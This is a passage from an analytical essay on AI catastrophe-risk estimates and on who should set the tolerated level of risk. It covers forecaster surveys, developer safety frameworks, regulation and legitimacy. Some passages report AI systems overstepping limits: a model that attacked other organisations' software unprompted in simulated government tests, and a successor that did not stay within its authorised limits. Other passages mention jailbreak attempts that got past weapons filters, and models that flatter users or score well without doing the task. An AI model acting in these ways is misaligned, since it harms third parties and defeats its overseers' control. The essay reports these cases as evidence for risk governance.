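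The specialists' forecasts about climate technology are a reason to hesitate before trusting their 3 percent over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The specialists also expected faster progress in that field than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and progress in AI happened to be rapid.

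Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, which is some evidence of real skill. However, the typical forecaster did not beat a simple rule of always predicting no change. That rule does well when most questions are about rare events that did not happen, but it would never predict a catastrophe.

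The institute had hoped to learn whether the best short-term forecasters had different views about extinction, and it found that they did not. The correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, so we cannot yet use a forecaster's record on benchmarks to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

The institute has since set up a regular panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts who underestimate progress do not necessarily underestimate the danger, since faster progress could also bring better safeguards. But it gives specialists less time to test each system before the next one arrives.

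### What the surveys count as a catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, about 15 percent of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the same as in the group's 2022 survey.

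Grace and colleagues asked another randomly chosen group how likely it was that people's *inability to control* advanced AI would lead to the same outcome. The median answer was 10 percent. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. The wording of the question apparently affected AI researchers' estimates, as it affected philosophers' choices in the meltdown case.

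This survey's respondents were experts in building AI systems, but most did not study catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from a project based partly at MIT, instead surveyed 272 people who worked on AI risk. Each needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions to qualify. Some nominated themselves, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers between rounds.

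The survey covered 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy and weapons. For each risk in their own area, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Participants thought that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. The highest estimate, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. That estimate fell to about 12 percent if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

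These figures look far more alarming than the earlier ones, but they measure something different.

| Study | Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Specialists | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament | Superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No deadline | 5% (median) |
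| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

In the last row, a financial loss alone can count as a catastrophe, so Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, would have qualified. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments, who used the threshold of 800 million deaths, put the risk by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The last row also gives a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was about three times the median.

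The choice of experts can also affect the estimates. People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to specialise in its dangers, and participants in the MIT survey rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates, that their participants were not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that participants disagreed most sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The survey gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities. This interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts, so surveying more of them would narrow it even if nobody learned more about the risk.

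### From an estimate to "intolerable"

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the survey, says that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. That may well be right, but the survey cannot establish it. Applying two of the British nuclear regulator's rules to the figure of 21.5 percent shows why.

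A 21.5 percent chance over five years is about 4.7 percent a year. If the catastrophe killed exactly 1 million of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's annual risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 170,000. That is well within the Health and Safety Executive's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. But the 4.7 percent annual chance of the catastrophe is more than 200 times the Executive's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people.

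The rules differ because one looks at each person's risk and the other at how many people die together. Ruth and Daniel disagree about which matters more, and a specialist in dangerous capabilities has no special knowledge that would settle it. (The reactor rules also assume a benefit from electricity, so they may not be the right comparison for AI.)

### Hinton, LeCun and the spread of estimates

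Surveys conceal how far apart well-qualified individuals can be. These are figures that four prominent people in AI gave in public between 2023 and 2025:

| | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| **Dario Amodei** | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| **Yoshua Bengio** | About 20% | AI turning out to be catastrophic |
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | 10 to 20% | AI causing human extinction within 30 years |
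| **Yann LeCun** | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. They know each other's work and arguments well. Yet Hinton's estimate of the risk is at least 1,000 times LeCun's, a wider gap than the factor of 100 between the board's limit of 1 in 10,000 and the legislature's limit of 1 in 100. Amodei runs the AI developer Anthropic, so nobody can accuse him of exaggerating the danger out of ignorance of the technology, though he may have other reasons to present his company as careful.

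The four may not mean quite the same thing, since a future can go very badly without anyone dying. But different definitions cannot explain most of the gap between Hinton and LeCun. LeCun thinks that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that people will be able to build safe objectives into the systems that do. Hinton worries that we have few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. These disagreements are partly factual, and better evidence could narrow them.

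Evidence about which estimate is right would probably arrive slowly, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it. Suppose an official thinks the true risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years is equally likely to be 15 percent, as Geoffrey Hinton might say, or 0.01 percent, as Yann LeCun might. If 30 years pass without a catastrophe, she should still give Hinton's figure a 46 percent chance of having been right, because even a 15 percent risk leaves an 85 percent chance that no catastrophe happens.

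This disagreement makes it very hard for anyone to claim authority on the grounds that they know the odds. At least one of the two men is badly wrong, so a Turing Award and decades of research do not guarantee an accurate estimate. An outsider who wants to obey whichever of them knows better faces a version of the credentials problem, though the question is factual, not moral.

Hinton has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50 percent, but that he gives a lower figure because people whose opinions he respects think the risk is smaller. This is reasonable, but it means his published figure partly reflects their views. If they have adjusted their figures towards his in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

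The official could average the estimates, but she would have to choose which kind of average to use, and knowing how neural networks work does not settle that choice. The ordinary average of 15 percent and 0.01 percent is about 7.5 percent. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining very different probabilities, is about 0.4 percent, or 19 times lower.

Ruth still cannot ignore the experts. If the whole risk came from the one system she was considering, both averages would be above her limit of 1 in 800, or 0.125 percent. Even if she were 90 percent sure that LeCun was right, the remaining 10 percent would give her an overall risk of about 1.5 percent, much as a small chance that a safety argument is flawed can outweigh the risk calculated in it. She would then have good reason to refuse permission, because the experts do not know that the risk is small. This is a much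 weaker claim than saying that they know how large it is.

Hinton and LeCun were also estimating the risk from AI in general, while a regulator usually has to decide about a particular system. Most systems presumably contribute very little to the total risk, but the experts have not said how to divide it among them.

### A small field with shared values

Some researchers specialize in extinction and similar disasters. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, who then worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study these risks, argued that their field was too small and too uniform to be trusted with the subject. They published a revised version in 2024.

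Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which holds that people should use technology to move beyond ordinary human limits, that the best future is the one with the largest total of well-being, and that the effects of our choices on the distant future usually matter most. They think few people hold all three views. Yet the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe under that definition.

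Cremer and Kemp argue that this affects the estimates as well as the ethics. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on flawed safety arguments, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although Ord's definition also covers a permanent collapse or dystopia. Anyone estimating the chance of a dystopia first has to decide what counts as one. Cremer and Kemp also say that where evidence is scarce, as with AI, a researcher's sense of the risk will partly reflect their "personal preferences, biases, and imagination", and that putting a number on it can make it look scientific.

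They describe a field concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, dependent on very wealthy donors, and led mostly by analytic moral philosophers. They want citizens' assemblies to consider the field's proposals and more kinds of people to do the research. One reason is fairness, since everyone bears the risk. They also cite work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more able people who think alike.

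In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a post accompanying the paper, Cremer reported that senior colleagues had tried to stop the paper's publication for fear of offending donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of this research. Several of the movement's funders replied that they welcomed such criticism and would not hold it against anyone. Their replies are some evidence that funders would not punish critics, but researchers may censor themselves even if that is true.

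Another, less friendly reply criticized the paper for often asserting its case instead of arguing for it, and for not mentioning how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic decision. The second criticism is important. A citizens' assembly would represent living people much better than a few philosophers do, but it could not include people who will be born in 2200, and the techno-utopians at least try to take them into account.

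People can also worry about extinction without accepting any of the three ideas. Ruth reached her limit of 1 in 800 by counting only people alive now. Most of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed work outside the field that Cremer and Kemp criticise, and their median estimate was 5 percent. They may have picked up the worry from that field, but they had the technical knowledge to reject it.

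I think the criticism of values is therefore stronger than the criticism of the estimates.

A uniform group is likely to share its mistakes, but Cremer and Kemp do not show whether those mistakes make its estimates of the risk too high or too low, and a more varied group might give a higher one. The 2022 tournament gives some support to their call for more variety, since the median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But its varied participants did not agree about extinction, and more variety would not give anyone the missing experience.

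### What specialists do know

Kahneman and Klein say most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. AI specialists also seem to have this kind of uneven skill.

AI specialists are good at finding out what an existing system can do. A tester can give a model 500 programming problems and count the correct answers the same day. Specialists also know a lot about how systems fail, such as by inventing facts, flattering the user, or scoring well on a task without doing it. They can reproduce these failures, change the training, and see whether the failures become rarer. This work has regular patterns and quick feedback, so it meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

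Specialists can also measure how well some safeguards work. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its model from helping people make weapons. About 10,000 automatically generated attempts to get round the model's restrictions succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent of the time with them. But determined people may find tricks that the testers missed, and a few participants in a public challenge soon afterwards got past a version of the filters.

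A hypothetical example shows the limits of this knowledge. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with making a dangerous virus, and 4.4 percent of them, or 44 people, succeed. Two specialists agree on these figures, but one thinks each of the 44 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills millions, and the other thinks the chance is 1 in a million. The first will put the annual risk at about 4 percent, and the second at about 1 in 23,000. Testing the model cannot settle their disagreement, because the answer depends on the 44 people's laboratory skills and intentions, and on how the virus would spread. Experts on disease and terrorism could help, but they have not seen such an attack either.

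The two specialists can still agree that halving the number of successful attempts would roughly halve this risk. They can also agree on which of two models is safer in this respect, and on whether a developer has tested its filters properly. An official who wants to know how to reduce the risk should therefore listen to them closely. But if she has set a limit of 1 in 800, she also needs to know whether the annual risk is 4 percent or 1 in 23,000, and the specialists cannot yet tell her.

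## Who has set the tolerated level of AI risk, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 no legislature had set a limit on the chance of catastrophe that AI developers may take. Developers kept releasing more capable models, and with each release they accepted some risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observes that companies settle the hard moral questions "implicitly" when they decide what to develop and release.

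### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required these documents. Each company decided what to do with models it owned and relied on its staff's technical knowledge to judge which abilities would be dangerous.

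All three frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises further safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might promise to add filters before releasing any model that can give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. Such promises are practical because a model's abilities are much easier to measure than its likelihood of causing an epidemic. But they leave out how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

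Suppose two developers adopt this threshold, and anyone who gets past the filters has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic. The annual risk also depends on how many people try and how many get through.

| | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Annual chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer A** | 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| **Developer B** | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
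| **Developer A, once more attackers use its model** | 10,000 | 1% | about 1 in 100 |

Developer A accepts ten times as much risk as Developer B under the same threshold. Its risk then rises tenfold again without any change to its model, filters or policy. The company has in effect chosen a risk tolerance, perhaps without anyone there calculating it.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the early frameworks mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when a developer has not linked them to a particular kind of accident.

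### Seoul, Brussels and California

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The wording does not specify who would decide which risks are intolerable. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or something else. The governments present had a legal mandate to set a limit themselves, but they used the summit to get companies to agree that a limit should exist.

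The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, they must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance and leave a safety margin when applying them. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for the possibility that a model may improve after testing, that the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and that people may find ways around the safeguards.

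The code regulates how a developer reasons about its risk limit, but the developer still chooses the limit. The code also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", so two companies could use the same word for very different risks.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own. The legislature defined a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it described the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Because developers can be fined for breaking their own commitments, a cautious lawyer might advise them to commit to less.

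### What the developers wrote down

By late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. The non-profit SaferAI graded them against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. On setting a risk tolerance every company scored below 25 percent, and these three did best:

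| Developer | Harm it wants to prevent | Highest chance of it the company would accept | Grade for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Not stated | 22% |
| **OpenAI** | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | 16% |
| **xAI** | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated | 13% |

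xAI may look stricter than OpenAI because it names a smaller disaster, but nobody can tell without the missing column. A company that accepted a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths would be accepting 10 expected deaths. One that accepted a 1 in a million chance of 5,000 deaths would be accepting 0.005.

Google DeepMind said it had set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it regarded its misalignment thresholds as exploratory. No company described a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate.

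SaferAI graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a brief framework would score badly. The graders also took their standard from an earlier proposal that some of them had written. But readers can check for themselves that the companies left out the probabilities, whatever standard they prefer.

The graders also highlighted clauses on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Anthropic's framework at the time said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival had already built something dangerous without equivalent ones, because the extra risk Anthropic caused "would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause.

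A developer could fairly say that the world gains little if it holds back alone, but every other developer can say the same. If each new model is allowed to add up to a tenth to the total risk from all the models before it, then after 25 releases the total could be almost 11 times what it was at the start, even if every company kept to its rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They compare the clauses with a French transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. That principle works tolerably well for railways because people had already decided that the existing trains were safe enough, whereas nobody had decided this about the existing AI models.

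### The decisions of 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

Anthropic made this decision on its own authority, mainly for the strategic reason that pausing might only hand the lead to a less careful developer. That is a serious consideration, but a farmer on another continent runs the same risk from a model whether its developer is ahead of its rivals or behind, so the size of the lead gives her no reason to find the risk acceptable. The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which should help outsiders examine Anthropic's estimates, even though the company weakened its commitment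 to act on them.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The 2025 version of that framework roughly defines a model at this level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some internal work, confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

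OpenAI judged both how dangerous Astra was and whether its safeguards were good enough. Its engineers probably knew more than anyone else about the danger. But whether the safeguards were good enough also depends on how much remaining danger is too much, which can't be determined from the rating because OpenAI bases it on what a model can do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked software that other organisations rely on, without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). No public rule set a maximum acceptable percentage, and the institute reported its results more than three weeks after the release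 began.

On the day the institute reported, news came out that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI presumably gave up revenue by doing this, which is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. But outsiders could not tell what limit, if any, separated this model from the previous one, which OpenAI had released.

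The next day President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Although an elected president signed it, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also does not set a tolerated level of risk. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, but needs some other standard to judge whether those rules permit too much risk.

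### "Who elected you?"

The journalist Anderson Cooper put this question to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, about Amodei himself and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in November 2025 (Rogelberg 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making such decisions, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation. When the interview aired, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

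In his answer, Amodei did not claim that technical knowledge or moral insight entitled him to decide. An executive in his position could still argue that somebody has to decide while governments do not, and that a cautious company is better than a reckless one. This may be a good reason to run such a company, but it does not oblige anyone else to accept the risks the company takes. Ownership entitles a company to withhold its technology, but not to endanger other people with it, just as owning a car does not entitle someone to drive it through a crowd.

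Critics say the people exposed to AI risk never agreed to it. Steven Boykey Sidley, writing in Daily Maverick in February 2026, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris: "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris also claims that the leaders of the top laboratories see a 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity and are willing to take that bet. This is his summary of what unnamed people believe. Sidley wants a public vote but admits he has no idea what to put on the ballot.

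His difficulty is real, since a ballot could ask whether to build more capable AI at all, what chance of catastrophe to accept, or who should decide from now on. Voters might reasonably answer differently for a model that finds new medicines than for one that finds flaws in banking software.

The newsletter Obsolete argued in November 2026 that any legitimate process would start with whether to build such systems. It said companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. It called one such exercise, in which about 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles that guide Anthropic's model, little more than "market research". That month, Amodei had written that AI must be governed by "legitimate democratic processes", in reply to an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI.

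Obsolete's best point is about timing. It quotes Amodei saying in February 2026 that he would not yet bring representative government into writing those principles "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that some form of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction but would take years. Since he thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027, the oversight might come after the decisions that most need it. He has also proposed something quicker. In Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), he says the government should be able, "in a narrow way", to block the release of unsafe models.

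Townhall takes the opposite side, arguing that a vote can confer legitimacy without competence. It argues that people are poor at imagining the future, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It concludes that no one should have elected Amodei or Altman, because they already answer to the market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build.

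The distinction between legitimacy and competence is sound, and democratic caution can lead to deaths, as it may have done when Germany closed its reactors. But customers punish a company when it harms them, not when it endangers a farmer who has never bought anything from it. Nor can a market punish a company for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. The worry about stalling innovation applies to voting on each invention, which hardly anyone proposes. Regulators limited the chance of catastrophic failure in airliners decades ago, and manufacturers have kept improving the planes. Townhall itself says that democracy belongs in deciding who holds power "and how far that power reaches", which seems clearly to include limiting the risk that a company may impose.

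Its appeal to elected government is stronger, but it depends on the government setting limits. Otherwise the company's own institutions are the only check. Anthropic's include a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can remove board members and Amodei, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. That makes him answerable to the trust, but not to the people exposed to the risk.

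These companies also have a lot of money at stake. Rogelberg reports that Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that people there constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Both remarks suggest that good values inside a company are not enough to make its judgment independent, though neither proves that Anthropic took too much risk.

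In February 2026 Anthropic also defied an elected government by refusing to drop its "red lines" on military use of its models, which covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Ma (2026) reports that Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with it. In CBS News' *Full interview*, Amodei said that crossing those lines would be "contrary to American values".

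Wanting governments to decide how much AI risk is acceptable can be consistent with refusing a government's request. Anthropic was declining to supply something, and a company can do that without a public mandate, just as a printer can turn down a pamphlet. A company needs much more justification to expose people to a danger they have not accepted. An elected government could therefore have the right to set a ceiling on risk without having the right to make every developer take as much risk as the ceiling allows.

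### The case for writing the limit down

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want developers and regulators to set risk thresholds, stated limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold might, for example, limit how much a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. They make five points in favour:

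- Such a limit concerns the harm itself, not an ability that may turn out to be harmless.
- It lets a company compare dangers in the same units and spend its safety budget where that does most good.
- It connects estimates to decisions, so that nobody can commission a risk assessment and then ignore it.
- A company that has named its limit beforehand will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
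- Developers remain free to find better safeguards, because the limit does not prescribe any.

The main objection remains the poor quality of AI risk estimates, and a limit gives companies a reason to make them worse. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the first estimate is 1 in 5,000, a developer who wants to go ahead only has to halve one uncertain assumption. Koessler and her co-authors suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that none of them estimates the total. But the developer should probably not choose the assessors.

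A further objection is that models have too many uses for their developers to foresee all the consequences. The paper argues that this only means a regulator has to specify which harms count. Those specifications can matter as much as the numerical limit. If a developer must keep each of five dangers below 1 in 10,000 a year, the combined risk could be about 1 in 2,000, and with six such developers, about 1 in 330. American regulators faced a small version of this problem with rocket launches. They limited each of three dangers to 30 in a million, and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

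The choice of period matters too. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

Copying the number from another industry does not work well either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Maritime regulators tried to weigh benefits more systematically. They used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit society seems to require for each expected death, then applied that ratio to ships. For AI, measuring benefit by revenue would undercount scientific discoveries, since most of their value never reaches the company that made them.

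As a compromise, the paper recommends that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds would, for now, inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives up part of the fourth advantage, because a company can find reasons to exceed a limit that only informs its decisions. The paper also suggests requiring a developer that exceeds the limit to notify a regulator, who could then veto the release, and this deals with the problem better.

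### What experts and the public say

Koessler and her co-authors call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set such limits. Many experts seem to want something broader. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The respondents came from universities, governments, companies and civil society, and rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

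| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **AI companies alone** | −1.43 |
| **AI companies alone for now, governments later** | −1.03 |
| **Governments alone** | −0.42 |
| **Governments and AI companies together** | −0.03 |
| **Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people** | 1.08 |

The statement about companies alone received the lowest rating of all 98 in the survey. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set received one of the highest, 1.54. So people who work on AI policy largely rejected the arrangement that existed in the United States at the time.

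The survey is evidence of what these experts want, but knowing about AI does not make someone an authority on who should have power over it. For example, when rating whom to consult, the respondents, of whom academics were the largest group, put academic and research institutions highest (1.43), well above the people most affected (1.04) and the general public (0.66). Some participants were cautious about wide participation because they thought most of the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a better reason to exclude the public from estimating the risk than from deciding how much risk to tolerate.

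The experts were divided or neutral on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, with an average of 0.00. They mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), other industries' limits (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). But they were neutral about Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from how people behave (−0.02).

Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation, in which 45 people took part. Participants found it through the website of an international policy body, by email or on LinkedIn, and at least three of them had also taken the expert survey. One of its six open questions was "What requirements should be imposed for systems that exceed any given threshold?" None of the questions was about how much risk people would accept. The consultation produced useful suggestions, but we cannot infer public opinion from it.

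Opinion polls come somewhat closer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation. This partly supports Obsolete's prediction that voters would refuse. But "proven safe", like a capability threshold, implies a tolerated level of risk without stating it. One respondent may have meant a risk of 1 in 100 and another no risk at all. The question also left out what people would give up by waiting.

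A better survey would copy the one Fischhoff and Slovic gave the League of Women Voters and ask about benefits as well as risks. It could describe a system expected to save 10 million lives, then ask for the highest chance of it killing everyone that would be worth accepting. Half the respondents should read about the chance that people die and half about the chance that they survive, because wording strongly affects such choices. Many would still be answering a question they had never thought about. A citizens' panel with several months to hear evidence would give more considered answers, though from far fewer people.

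### Specialists estimate, a public body decides

Most of these proposals would have specialists estimate the risk and a public body decide how much to accept. Aviation already works roughly like this. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in the United States. Its limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers must then show that their design meets it. Nuclear regulators, too, set their limits under powers a legislature gave them.

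The arrangement uses the engineers' knowledge of how things fail without assuming they have special insight into how many deaths are tolerable. It also avoids the credentials problem in setting the limit, because the regulator's right to set one comes from the law rather than from being wiser than other people.

But a strict public limit achieves little if the company that wants approval also controls the risk estimate. In aviation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment for the 737 MAX. Faulty assumptions about the plane's flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

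This is a bigger problem for AI because developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about terrorists and other attackers. A regulator would need access to the models and staff able to make their own estimates. The UK's tests of Astra suggest that a government body can do part of this work, but it would also need the power to delay a release until it had finished.

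Aviation regulators can also check whether their limit is being met by counting failures, but no regulation could make this possible for a limit on the risk of extinction from AI. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year should suffer one such failure about every 20 years if it meets the limit, so a regulator that sees one every year knows that something is wrong.

So a public body would have to do more than set a numerical limit. In the virus example, one specialist's estimate was above the limit of 1 in 800 and the other's was below it. Which estimate to use depends on whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one. The legislature would have to decide that. It could, for instance, require a developer to show that the highest estimate any independent assessor will defend in public is within the limit. A developer could not then win approval just by finding one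 assessor with a low estimate, but one assessor with a high estimate could delay a useful model for a long time.

The kind of panel the surveyed experts favoured could help draft such a rule. Companies should give evidence to the panel, but there is little reason to give them a vote, since the experts' main worry was conflicts of interest. A legislature would have to adopt the panel's proposals before they could bind any developer.

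Amodei's complaint about slow legislatures is a fair objection to writing detailed technical requirements into law. It is a weaker objection to a short law that sets an aim, names the body responsible, and lets that body hold back a model while checking it. Capability thresholds would still be useful under such a law, because testers can apply them quickly. The developer would have to explain publicly how the thresholds keep the risk below a limit that someone else had set.
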